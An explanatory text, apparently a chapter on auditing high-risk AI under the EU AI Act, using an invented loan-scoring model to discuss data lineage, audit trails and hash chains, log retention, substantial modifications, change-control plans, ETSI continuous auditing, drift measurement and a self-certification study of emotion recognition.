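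Developers usually track code with Git, a program that keeps every saved state and gives each one an identifier computed from its contents. Data are harder to track. The supplier's table of loans changes daily as borrowers repay, so its name does not identify the data used to train version 4 of the model. Data Version Control (DVC) keeps a fixed copy of the dataset and puts a small file into Git containing the dataset's digest, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a model file. A single Git identifier then covers both the code and the data.

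*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such techniques. One project used Git and DVC to track its datasets, the labels people added, and who added them. Another system computes a digest for every dataset, script, settings file and model, then computes one digest over all of these and stores it in an outside ledger. If someone later replaces even one loan in the training data, the dataset's digest changes, and the overall digest no longer matches the one in the ledger.

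Lineage is most useful for comparing versions, for example to find out why application 48,213 scored higher under version 4 than under version 3. Suppose the auditor finds that both versions use the same code and settings, but that version 4 was also trained on 80,000 loans made during a recession. Those loans are a plausible cause of the higher score, though the supplier would have to retrain version 4 without them to be sure.

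The registry should also record each version's status, such as candidate, approved, in service or retired, and who changed it. An approval needs the approver's name, the exact version, the test report the approver relied on and any conditions, such as a cut-off between 20% and 30%. Suppose the test included too few applicants over 75, and the head of risk waived the requirement for that group until 31 March. If version 4 was still scoring people over 75 on 3 April, it was doing so without a valid approval, and an auditor could discover this by comparing the two dates. As with the automatic checks described earlier, software can also block a release when an approval is missing.

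### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document on a model's intended use, test results and limitations. A datasheet describes a dataset, including where it came from and what it leaves out. Both give an auditor a good introduction, but they describe a model or dataset at one moment. Nirujan and colleagues report that documents written by hand after development soon stop matching the code and data they describe. One remedy in their review is a tool that prompts developers to write documentation while they program and links each passage to the relevant code.

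Model cards and datasheets also cover only part of what the AI Act requires. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier comparison of the six most widely used formats, in which AI Factsheets covered the most information and model cards came next. The formats for datasets covered data well but lacked technical information about the system. A later comparison of 36 formats found a gap in their descriptions of the whole system and the context of its use. An accurate model card for version 4 could therefore omit the lender's rule of using the higher debt figure, which matters most to this applicant.

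Golpayegani and colleagues propose a summary for human readers paired with a machine-readable version. If the credit register announced that a year of its data was wrong, the supplier could search the machine-readable records for every model trained on that year instead of reading through its documents. The proposal predates the final Act, so a company using it would have to check its fields against the current text.

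### Additional records for language models

Suppose the applicant had attached a letter that mentioned the repayment, and the lender uses a language model to extract facts from such letters. The model did not report the repayment. To find out why, the auditor needs several more records:

- the complete prompt, since an instruction to list "current debts" may have led the model to leave out a repaid one
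- any documents that the software retrieved and added to the prompt, as they stood that day
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words
- the exact release of the model, as well as its product name
- the answer itself

The most important sampling setting is the temperature, T. A language model gives every possible next word a score z, and the software picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T). If there are only two candidates and one scores a point higher, the software picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5.

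Because of this randomness, the model may find the repayment when the auditor reruns the same prompt, so one rerun proves little. The auditor can learn more from 100 reruns. If the model misses the repayment in 60 of them, the lender has a systematic problem that probably affected other applicants too, whereas a single miss means the error is rare.

The auditor can rerun the prompt only while the supplier still offers that release. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and they retire old models. The lender should therefore specify the release in its contract, or choose a model whose parameters it can store. The same problem arises when a company uses one language model to check another. Nirujan and colleagues warn that a checking procedure validated on one version may behave differently after the supplier's next update.

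### A design for a single audit trail

Companies often have many of these records, but spread across experiment trackers, release software, configuration files and emails. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose bringing them together in a single time-ordered trail. They designed it for language models, but most of it would work equally well for the loan model. It has three layers:

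1. The capture layer consists of small programs attached to the tools developers already use. Each one sends a record when something happens, such as the start of a training run or a change of prompt. People add their own decisions in the same format, as approvals, waivers or attestations (for example, that the company holds a licence for its data).
2. The store layer adds each record to the end of a log and protects it against later changes.
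3. The use layer lets auditors check that the log is intact, filter it and export part of it as evidence. It can also record who looked at what.

Every record has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An auditor can filter by deployment to see approvals and technical changes on a single timeline. Industries and regulators can add their own rules, such as requiring approval before every high-risk deployment.

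The lender and the supplier would each keep an audit trail, and the supplier would not want to share its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to a record, with the model version and a few digests. The lender's auditor could then confirm that version 4 came from a particular training run without seeing the loans used in it. The auditor would still have to take the supplier's word for what the full record contains, unless an authority demanded the record and compared it with its digest.

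The paper illustrates the design with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could learn from the trail which version was answering customers, which prompt template it used, and who had approved its release and any emergency fixes. They would still need to interview staff to find out why the customer received that advice, because a sequence of events does not show what caused what.

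Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library that implements part of the design. It records training runs, web requests and approvals in a text file, but has no encryption or access controls. They think adding it takes modest effort, which is plausible for a few lines of code in a training script. They have not tried it in a working company, where getting busy managers to write down honest reasons for a waiver may be harder.

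### How a hash chain reveals an edit

The store layer can protect the log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest computed from its own contents and the previous entry's digest:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

H is the hash function that computes the digests. The Python library uses a standard one called SHA-256.

In a toy version, the chain starts from 1, and each new digest is the last three digits of the sum of 31 times the previous digest and 17 times the score in the entry. Suppose the lender's software wrongly refused someone with a score of 24%, which is below the cut-off, and an employee later changes the logged score to 34% to hide the mistake.

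| Entry | True score | Original digest | Score after the edit | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 235 | 12 | 235 |
| 2 | 24 | 693 | 34 | 863 |
| 3 | 19 | 806 | 19 | 076 |

If the employee changes only the score, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 863 for entry 2 but finds 693 in the log. If the employee also replaces 693 with 863, entry 2 looks correct, but the auditor gets 076 for entry 3 and finds 806. To hide the change, the employee would have to rewrite every digest from the edited entry to the end of the log.

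This is easy for someone with full control of the log, because computing a digest requires no secret. Cutting off the end of the chain also leaves no trace, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. An auditor who recomputes the chain can therefore detect alteration and truncation only if someone outside has a copy of a later digest. Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing the chain detects both, and they mention such outside anchoring as an option for companies that want stronger protection. It should be standard for a high-risk system. The lender could send the latest digest to its auditor every evening. It could then falsify any of a day's roughly 270 entries undetected only until that evening's digest is sent.

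Even an anchored chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the log recorded 34% for an applicant whom the model had scored at 24%, the chain would protect the false figure as well as it protects a true one. The auditor has to compare the log with other evidence, such as a rerun of the model on the stored inputs or the applicant's letter.

The chain also doesn't show whether the lender left anything out, because a decision that was never logged leaves no gap. To check for missing decisions, the auditor needs a count from another source. If the credit register billed the lender for 100,000 enquiries last year and the log contains 99,640 decisions, the lender needs to explain the other 360 enquiries. Some applicants may have withdrawn before the model scored them, but the lender should be able to name those applicants.

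### Logging duties and data protection

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match.

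Credit scoring has no such list, and none of these purposes mentions an individual dispute. The supplier could argue that daily totals are enough to monitor the model, although nobody could reconstruct application 48,213 from them. Standards may eventually settle what the log must contain. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Until they are finished, the lender should specify the log's contents in its contract with the supplier.

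According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have the same minimum for the logs they control. These duties, like the others for Annex III systems, apply from December 2027.

The refusal in this case is eight months old, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs of it to show the auditor. The lender would struggle to argue that six months is appropriate for loans that take years to repay. Financial institutions must also keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

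Data protection law, by contrast, forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires. The amended Act, in the version marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), leaves that law fully in force. A log that records 300 facts about each of 100,000 loan applicants a year grows by 30 million facts annually, many of them about people who never got a loan. Such a log would attract thieves and make it easy to use the data in ways the applicants never expected.

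But deleting the facts early can also harm applicants, because the lender can then no longer check the explanation it owes them. The law lets an organisation keep data it needs to fulfil a legal duty or defend a legal claim. A reasonable period for keeping the full record would therefore be the time an applicant has to challenge the refusal in court, which differs between countries.

A hash chain makes deletion harder, because removing or blanking an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the facts in an ordinary database and put only their digest in the log. The lender can then delete the facts without breaking the chain. Ojewale and colleagues similarly recommend keeping digests and redacted summaries in the trail, with references to fuller logs under stricter access controls.

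A digest alone does not hide simple facts, however. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can almost instantly find the one that matches a digest. The lender should add a long random number to each application's facts before computing the digest, and delete that number together with the facts. Once they are deleted, the log still shows that the lender made a decision at 14:02 on 3 April, but nobody can replay the decision.

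Training data raise the same conflict. If a former borrower has their data erased, the supplier can no longer rebuild version 4 exactly. The supplier can still produce the digest of the original dataset, which would reveal if another dataset had been substituted but can't be used to recover the erased loan record.

### What developers record in practice

In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined what developers log in 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use software libraries for fairness, privacy, explanation or security. They found 2,937 relevant logging statements, which are commands that write to a log. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 340.

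| What the statement logs | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 5.0% |
| Model parameters | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

Foalem and colleagues found no logging of fairness, privacy or explanation metrics. If none of the 329 logging statements with a clear purpose concerned fairness, then by the zero-failure formula, fairness statements make up less than about 0.9% of all such statements, at 95% confidence. An auditor relying on these logs could often find out how fast a model had learned, but not whether it had refused one group more often than another.

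The finding is less serious than it looks, because only 14 of the 85 projects used fairness functions. Developers also save results outside their logs. In one credit-risk project, they wrote fairness metrics to a spreadsheet. An auditor could use that file if someone had kept it and linked it to a model version. The study also covers open-source code, much of it from research, and a regulated lender may keep better records in its live systems.

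The researchers also sent a survey to 2,735 contributors and received 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8%. Of these, 21 agreed that logging for fairness was vital, but the questions invited agreement by asking whether respondents agreed that some kind of logging was important. Respondents' accounts of their own practice are more informative. Twenty said they recorded or considered accuracy and similar metrics, while nobody mentioned metrics of individual fairness, which check whether a model treats similar people alike. One respondent explained that "the top-down commitment is missing".

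Nirujan and colleagues reviewed tools that could improve this. They found 2,131 different records in a database search, read 455 in full and kept 29. They added 11 studies from the references in the selected papers and another four from recent conferences. Many of the 44 studies propose an architecture or test a prototype, while fewer evaluate one in realistic production or over a long period. Human oversight also received relatively little attention, which is consistent with the missing reasons in the invented lender's case file.

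The way papers were selected may make prototypes look more common than they are. A study had to contribute something practical, such as a mechanism, method or tool, which favours papers by people who have just built one. Companies that have run such systems for years have less reason to publish. The two reviewers who screened the papers also often disagreed about what to include. Their agreement on the full texts was 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion.

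Still, other evidence points the same way. The review cites a study of 53,925 open-source repositories in which developers had adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for checking models after release. Tracking experiments helps developers straight away, while an audit trail mostly helps someone else, months later. (Foalem and colleagues' study is itself among the 44, so the review is not independent confirmation of it.)

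With so little evidence from live systems, the lender has to test its own records before anyone disputes a decision. Its auditor could draw 59 refusals at random from eight months ago and ask staff to reconstruct each one, from the applicant's form to the name of the person who approved the model. If they succeed every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that period's refusals cannot be reconstructed. If they fail, the lender can find out which record is missing and start keeping it.

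## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

Suppose a testing company certified version 4 of the invented loan model, and the lender now uses version 5. The certificate does not cover version 5, whose 500 trees all differ from those in version 4. The certificate is also becoming weaker evidence about version 4, because the test used people who applied before that version was released.

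Changes other than retraining on new data can also alter the system itself. If the lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters, an employee can change what the model extracts by editing one line of the prompt, and the supplier can do so by replacing the model. Small routine changes can do real damage, as with the chatbot in Paul and Nandy's study, whose owner rebuilt its document collection every week without reassessing it.

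The population can also change while the system stays the same, as in a recession. Traditional audits usually take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, an introduction by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS to its auditing method. With yearly audits, a fault that starts at a random moment goes unexamined for six months on average, during which the lender handles 50,000 applications.

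### The legal test for a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the provider makes the change, they become the provider and have to carry out the assessment.

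CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, traces this test to EU product law in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Under that law, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment. The Commission's guide to the law, known as the Blue Guide, says manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. If the invented supplier added bank transactions to the loan model's inputs, it would have to repeat the accuracy and bias tests, but could probably reuse its evidence that staff can overrule a score.

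The CERRE paper's hardest cases involve software that ranks job applicants. In one, the employer retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance across demographic groups shifts slightly. In another, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor provides, which changes the risk but not the code or training data. In a third, the vendor replaces the underlying language model, which changes the accuracy significantly. The paper leaves all three cases open because the answer depends largely on what was anticipated in the initial assessment.

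Whether a change requires a new assessment also depends on what "affects compliance" means. If retraining raises the loan model's wrongful refusal rate from 7.8% to 8.1%, the model has become worse but may still pass the 9% limit. A strict reading would require a new assessment after almost every retraining, since some error rate always changes. It seems more sensible to ask whether the system still meets its acceptance criteria and whether the change creates a risk that those criteria don't cover. CERRE similarly proposes looking for significant effects, with numerical thresholds where feasible and lists of changes that do and don't count. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

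One of the test's two notable gaps is that it does not cover changes in the population, because the definition requires a change to the AI system. An unchanged model needs no new conformity assessment under this rule, even if a recession has doubled its error rate.

The other gap arises when one system uses another's output. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk, a second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, within a plan declared in advance. The update improves its accuracy for elderly patients, but the other two systems now receive scores on a scale that their makers never tested. The alarm system can therefore perform worse even though its maker has changed nothing. The same could happen in lending if the credit register recalibrated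 a score that the loan model uses.

A supplier that wants to keep the exemption for systems already on sale before December 2027 has a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged, even when retraining would improve it.

### Changes planned in advance

The Act allows for planned changes in two places. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The loan model does not learn in service, so that rule does not apply to it, but the general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. The supplier can therefore plan its retraining and avoid a new conformity assessment each time.

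A plan can be too broad, however. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the initial assessment. If the supplier wrote only that it would "retrain the model as necessary", the plan would cover almost every change without restricting any.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises many medical devices before sale, has a more developed procedure. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together. After approval, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should have three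 parts, which would also suit the loan model.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA asks for | Invented version for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain every quarter on the latest three years of completed loans, with the same 300 facts and at most 500 trees |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release, with acceptance criteria | Test on 3,000 new creditworthy applicants and extra members of small groups. Release only if the upper confidence bound is below 9% overall and for each group |
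| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Loans from a recession could make the model too strict with young applicants, so the test covers those under 30 separately |

If a retrained medical model fails the tests in its protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer may also have to submit a new application to change the plan itself or to make a change outside it, such as a new use.

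The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA can reject a vague description or a weak test before the device is sold. In the EU, a notified body can do the same for many medical devices, but the loan model's supplier assesses itself, so it approves its own plan. The lender could partly compensate for this by having an outside auditor review the plan before signing the contract.

Small changes can add up even under a good plan. If the plan allowed each version a wrongful refusal rate half a percentage point higher than the last, the rate could rise from 7% to 9% in a year of quarterly retraining, although no single step looked alarming. Each version should therefore also have to meet the fixed 9% limit.

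Each retraining also adds to the risk of a mistaken pass, because the new version takes another test that it could pass by luck. In the worst case, with 20 retrainings in five years and every version right at the limit, the chance that at least one passes at 95% confidence is about 64%. Quarterly retraining would also use up 12,000 creditworthy test applicants a year, because each test needs fresh ones. The supplier might do better to retrain once a year and test more thoroughly.

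Running a new version alongside the old one, without acting on the new scores, is a safe way to test it. But letting version 5 decide real applications before it has passed would amount to testing it in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that the Act's exemption for research and testing excludes such tests, but Article 60 offers a regulated route for testing high-risk systems this way.

### Monitoring, suspension and renewal

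Post-market monitoring is supposed to catch what the rule on substantial modifications misses. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the maker of the hospital's alarm system should notice when the risk scores change. The loan supplier needs the lender's data to do this monitoring, so their contract should specify what data the lender sends and how often.

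The supplier must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The European Union's 2026 amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. The duties for lending systems apply only three months later, so a supplier that waits for the template will have little time to build the software needed to carry out the plan.

If the supplier finds that its model no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model as appropriate, and to inform the lender. This applies even if the model hasn't changed. If the lender has reason to think that using the model as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority.

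Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in Annex I products. The notified body can renew the certificate after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Under Annex VII, a provider must inform the notified body before making a change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

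The loan model has no such certificate, and the supplier's own declaration of conformity has no expiry date. The issuer of a private certificate sets its rules, so a lender that pays extra for one should check whether it covers retrained versions, when it expires and what would make the issuer withdraw it. If the supplier retrains the model every quarter, a certificate valid for four years would have to cover 16 versions.

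### ETSI's continuous audit, step by step

ETSI's technical specification of January 2026, TS 104 008, which also defines the documentation profiles described earlier, divides continuous auditing into six steps.

1. Scoping. The organisation collects every requirement that applies to the system in one document. If sources conflict, the law takes precedence over harmonised standards, and those take precedence over industry practice and company policy. For the loan model, the document would include Article 15's demand for an appropriate level of accuracy.
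2. Operationalisation. The organisation divides the requirements into quality dimensions, such as accuracy, and identifies the risks under each. It then derives measurable requirements, metrics, thresholds and methods of measurement. The result is a file that people can read and software can use directly as its settings. Stakeholders approve it at the start and again after significant changes.
3. Evidence gathering. Software collects logs, parameters and data samples and calculates the metrics. It does this on a schedule, whenever the organisation deploys a new model, and after events such as a drop in performance.
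4. Automated analysis. Software compares each measurement with its threshold and lists the deviations.
5. Reporting. A report links each result to the requirement behind it and updates the system's conformity status. If a result misses its threshold, the status is adjusted or revoked.
6. Follow-up. The organisation corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

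An auditor can trace any result back to the legal requirement behind it. Suppose a report on the loan model gives an upper confidence bound of 9.3% on the wrongful refusal rate for applicants under 30. The auditor can trace this metric to a quality dimension (unwanted bias), then to the risk that the lender turns away young people who would repay, and finally to Article 10's requirement to examine data for possible biases. The auditor can also start from Article 10 and look for measurements that support compliance. If there are none, the supplier has no measured evidence on that point.

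ETSI also covers systems with parts from several suppliers. The file can include a check that queries a component's supplier for its current conformity status. If the company behind the lender's letter-reading model withdrew its own status, the lender's next report would show it. The check helps only if the supplier's criteria match the lender's use, because a model that summarises news well may still miss repaid debts.

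Operationalisation deserves the most scrutiny, because every later step only implements the decisions made there. The organisation under audit leads this step, and any risk it accepts instead of reducing is left out of the assessment. If the loan supplier accepted the risk of errors among applicants over 75, the software would never measure those errors, and every report could be accurate and show full conformity. An outside reviewer should therefore see the list of accepted risks as well as the thresholds.

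### Roles and assessment paths

The specification separates three roles. The auditee is responsible for the system and runs the measurements, the auditing party judges the evidence, and the attesting body states whether the system conforms. One organisation can fill more than one role, depending on the path.

| Path | Auditee | Auditing party | Attesting body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The loan supplier | The loan supplier | The loan supplier | A recorded status |
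| Third-party assessment | The loan supplier | An outside auditor | Usually the same auditor | An audit opinion or report |
| Certification | The loan supplier | An accredited certification body | The same certification body | A certificate, or its refusal or revocation |

Under self-assessment, the supplier fills all three roles, so the structure organizes the work but doesn't make the assessment independent. The certification path starts with a report from one of the other two paths, and the certification body then audits that report and the evidence behind it.

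ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which the certification body's software could update, renew or revoke automatically using a continuous stream of evidence. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. A buyer could check the certificate's current status instead of relying on a date from two years ago.

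But the certification body still receives its evidence from the supplier it is judging. If the supplier left out the applications from its worst day, the certification software would correctly apply the rules to incomplete data. The certification body could guard against this with the independent counts and test applications described earlier.

TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI acknowledges that the Act does not explicitly require the method in the specification, but expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment. There is little public evidence of how well the method works. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025) describes a proof of concept that applied it to a model that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire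 on AI in medical devices.

### Measuring drift with the population stability index

One of the specification's two worked examples concerns drift. A fictional company forecasts demand for an online shop, and its software compares recent data with the training data every day. It uses the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of a fact has moved:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

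The software sorts the values into ranges, or bins. eᵢ is the share of the training data in bin i, and aᵢ is the share of current data in the same bin. If the two shares are equal in every bin, the index is 0.

Suppose the loan model's supplier divides the incomes in the training data into four bins, each with 25% of borrowers. A year later, far more applicants have low incomes.

| Income bin | Training share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
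|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

The loan model's index is about 0.23. ETSI cites a common rule of thumb that values below 0.1 are stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 show moderate drift, and higher values show major drift. The limit in the example is 0.20, so the loan model would fail. The fictional forecaster's index reaches 0.27 and stays above the limit for three days. Its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model and adjust how it prepares the data.

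The index doesn't show whether the change is dangerous. If the shares had moved the other way, to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the index would also be 0.23, although wealthier applicants are probably less of a worry. The model may also handle the new applicants well if its training data included enough people like them.

A low index does not prove that a model is safe either. If interest rates rise, borrowers with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often. The inputs have not changed, so the index stays at 0 while the model's predictions become too optimistic. The index can also miss new combinations of facts when the software checks each fact separately. Suppose half of all applicants have low incomes and half have high debts, but the share with both rises from 25% to 40%. Both indexes remain at 0, even though this combination is what made application 48,213 so risky.

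Small groups can also trigger false alarms by chance. A group that makes up 2% of the lender's applicants submits about 40 applications a week. With four bins, the index for one fact would exceed 0.20 in about 5% of weeks even if nothing had changed. If the software checked all 300 facts for this group, it would raise about 15 false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop reading them. The supplier should combine several weeks of data for small groups and check only the facts that affect the score most.

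Retraining can also clear an alarm without solving the problem. Once the supplier retrains the model on recent data, those data become the new basis for comparison, and the index falls to nearly 0 even if the new model is worse. The supplier therefore has to test the retrained model against its acceptance criteria before restoring its conformity status.

ETSI (2026) writes in its announcement of the specification that providers and auditors can set up a framework to detect non-conformities in real time. This is realistic for changes in the inputs, but not for lending errors. If the lender counts a loan as a default when the borrower misses three payments in the first year, it won't have complete results for January's loans until the following January. If the wrongful refusal rate rose from 8% to 12%, the lender would refuse about 3,600 more creditworthy people before the first month's results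 were complete. Even then, it would see the rise only if it had approved a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores.

While the lender waits for the outcomes, it can watch for earlier signs of a problem, such as missed first payments, a sudden rise in refusals or staff overruling more scores. These signs don't measure wrongful refusals directly, but together with the index they can help the lender decide where to look. It could then have a person review refusals in the affected group.

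### A leak rate that passed

The specification's other example covers errors that software can check for immediately. A fictional company's assistant summarises customer support tickets and drafts replies, and it must not reveal personal data such as names or phone numbers. Each week and after every new release, software scans a sample of the assistant's outputs and logs. The company allows leaks in at most 0.5% of the sample. The scan finds leaks in 0.3%, so the report gives the status "conformant".

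The report does not state how many outputs the software scanned. If it found 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound, calculated the same way as for the loan model's failures, would be about 0.77%, so the true rate could be well above the limit. To support the claim with a measured rate of 0.3%, the company would need to scan about 3,700 outputs and find no more than 11 leaks.

Comparing the measured rate with the limit can wrongly pass or fail a system. With 1,000 outputs a week, an assistant whose true leak rate is 0.7% would pass about 30% of the time, and one with an acceptable rate of 0.4% would fail about 21% of the time. A certificate tied to such results could be revoked and restored every few weeks by chance alone. It would be better to renew the certificate only if the upper bound on the leak rate is below the limit, and to suspend it automatically only if the lower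 bound is above the limit. Results in between should lead to more tests.

The scanner can also miss leaks. It combines a search for patterns, such as email addresses, with an AI model that recognises names. If it finds only 60% of leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.5%, before allowing for sampling error. ETSI's rules require an organisation to identify such sources of uncertainty, including those in AI-based testing tools, but the example does not do so.

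The reason for the 0.5% limit is also weak. The example allows more than zero because detectors raise false alarms, which often make zero impractical. That is a reason to have a person check the alarms, but not to accept real leaks. If the assistant wrote 100,000 replies a month, up to 500 of them could expose personal data without breaching the limit.

### Matching the response to the change

For the loan model, the supplier and the lender should agree in advance how to respond to each kind of change, because once a change happens, both will be under pressure to choose the cheapest response. The responses below assume the quarterly retraining plan and the permitted cut-off range of 20% to 30%. All the cases are invented.

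| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake on the staff screen | Logged note | It has no effect on scores or on how staff understand them |
| The lender lowers the cut-off from 25% to 23% | Logged note with the approver's name, and a check of refusals by group | The supplier tested the whole permitted range |
| The supplier updates a software library | Replay of past applications, and a full test if any decision changes | Rounding or the handling of blank fields may differ |
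| The stability index for income reaches 0.23 | Investigation, and human review of refusals in the affected group | Applicants have changed, but nobody yet knows whether errors have increased |
| The supplier retrains the model as planned, and it passes | Updated documentation and release as a new version | The initial assessment covered this change |
| The supplier retrains the model as planned, and it fails | No release. The old version stays in use if it still meets the criteria | The plan allows only versions that pass |
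| A new language model reads applicants' letters | Tests of the extracted facts before use, and a new assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Different facts can lead to different decisions |
| The supplier adds bank transactions to the inputs | New conformity assessment | The plan covers only the original 300 facts, and the new data may affect accuracy and bias |
| The lender sets the cut-off at 15% | Immediate return to the permitted range, or a new assessment with the lender as provider | The supplier never tested this setting, which would probably increase wrongful refusals |
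| The lender starts using the score to price life insurance | New assessment before use, with the lender as provider | The intended purpose has changed |
| Tests show that wrongful refusals exceed 9% for applicants under 30 | Suspension of automatic refusals for that group, correction and a new test | The model no longer meets its criteria |
| The supplier cannot correct the fault | Withdrawal of the model and its certificate | No valid basis remains for using it |

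## What trials and audit laws have shown

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), a team in Austria, assessed an AI system, found that it fell short, rebuilt it and assessed it again. Their paper, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, covers the software behind RIOT, an interactive film installation. A webcam films the viewer's face, a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes to match. The AI Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, although little is at stake in an art gallery.

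### The emotion recognition system

The team used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor gathers evidence and uses it to argue that the system is good enough.

In two earlier studies, the researchers had tested RIOT's original software, EmoPy, against the catalogue. EmoPy failed several requirements, but nobody was developing it any more, so they could only list the faults. For the 2026 study, they rebuilt the network from its published description to get a version they could change, and then improved it.

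| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Images before artificial variations | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

EmoPy's documentation reported accuracy, which looked tolerable, but gave no hint of the low confidence. With four emotions to choose from, a network that knows nothing would give each one 25%. Entropy measures the same problem over all four probabilities:

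H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Its maximum is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, when all four are equal, so the original network's output was almost as uncertain as possible. The researchers found this only by running the network, and they conclude that an assessor who reads documents without testing can miss serious faults.

The researchers count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, which is only partly right. A network that is right 68% of the time should be about 68% confident on average. If the averages cover the same images, the improved version is overconfident by about ten points, and the calibration test described earlier for credit scores would show this. The gain in accuracy is also less certain than it looks, because they tested the two versions on different sets of images.

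The fairness results depend on which groups are compared. Accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men. It was nearly 70% for white people and 62% for African-Americans, a gap of 7.85 percentage points that the researchers called acceptable without saying how large a gap would be unacceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.6%, compared with more than 68% for everyone younger. Another AI model had estimated the sex, race and age of the people in the original pictures, so some may be in the wrong group.

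The researchers left this last gap because they could not find more pictures of old people and did not consider them RIOT's main audience. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness requirements, though they said that in other settings someone would have to fix the problem before certification. The system did worse on people over 70 than the rejected version had done overall. Its accuracy on blurred images was 54.9%, below the 60% minimum, but the researchers accepted this because whoever runs the installation can keep the camera in focus.

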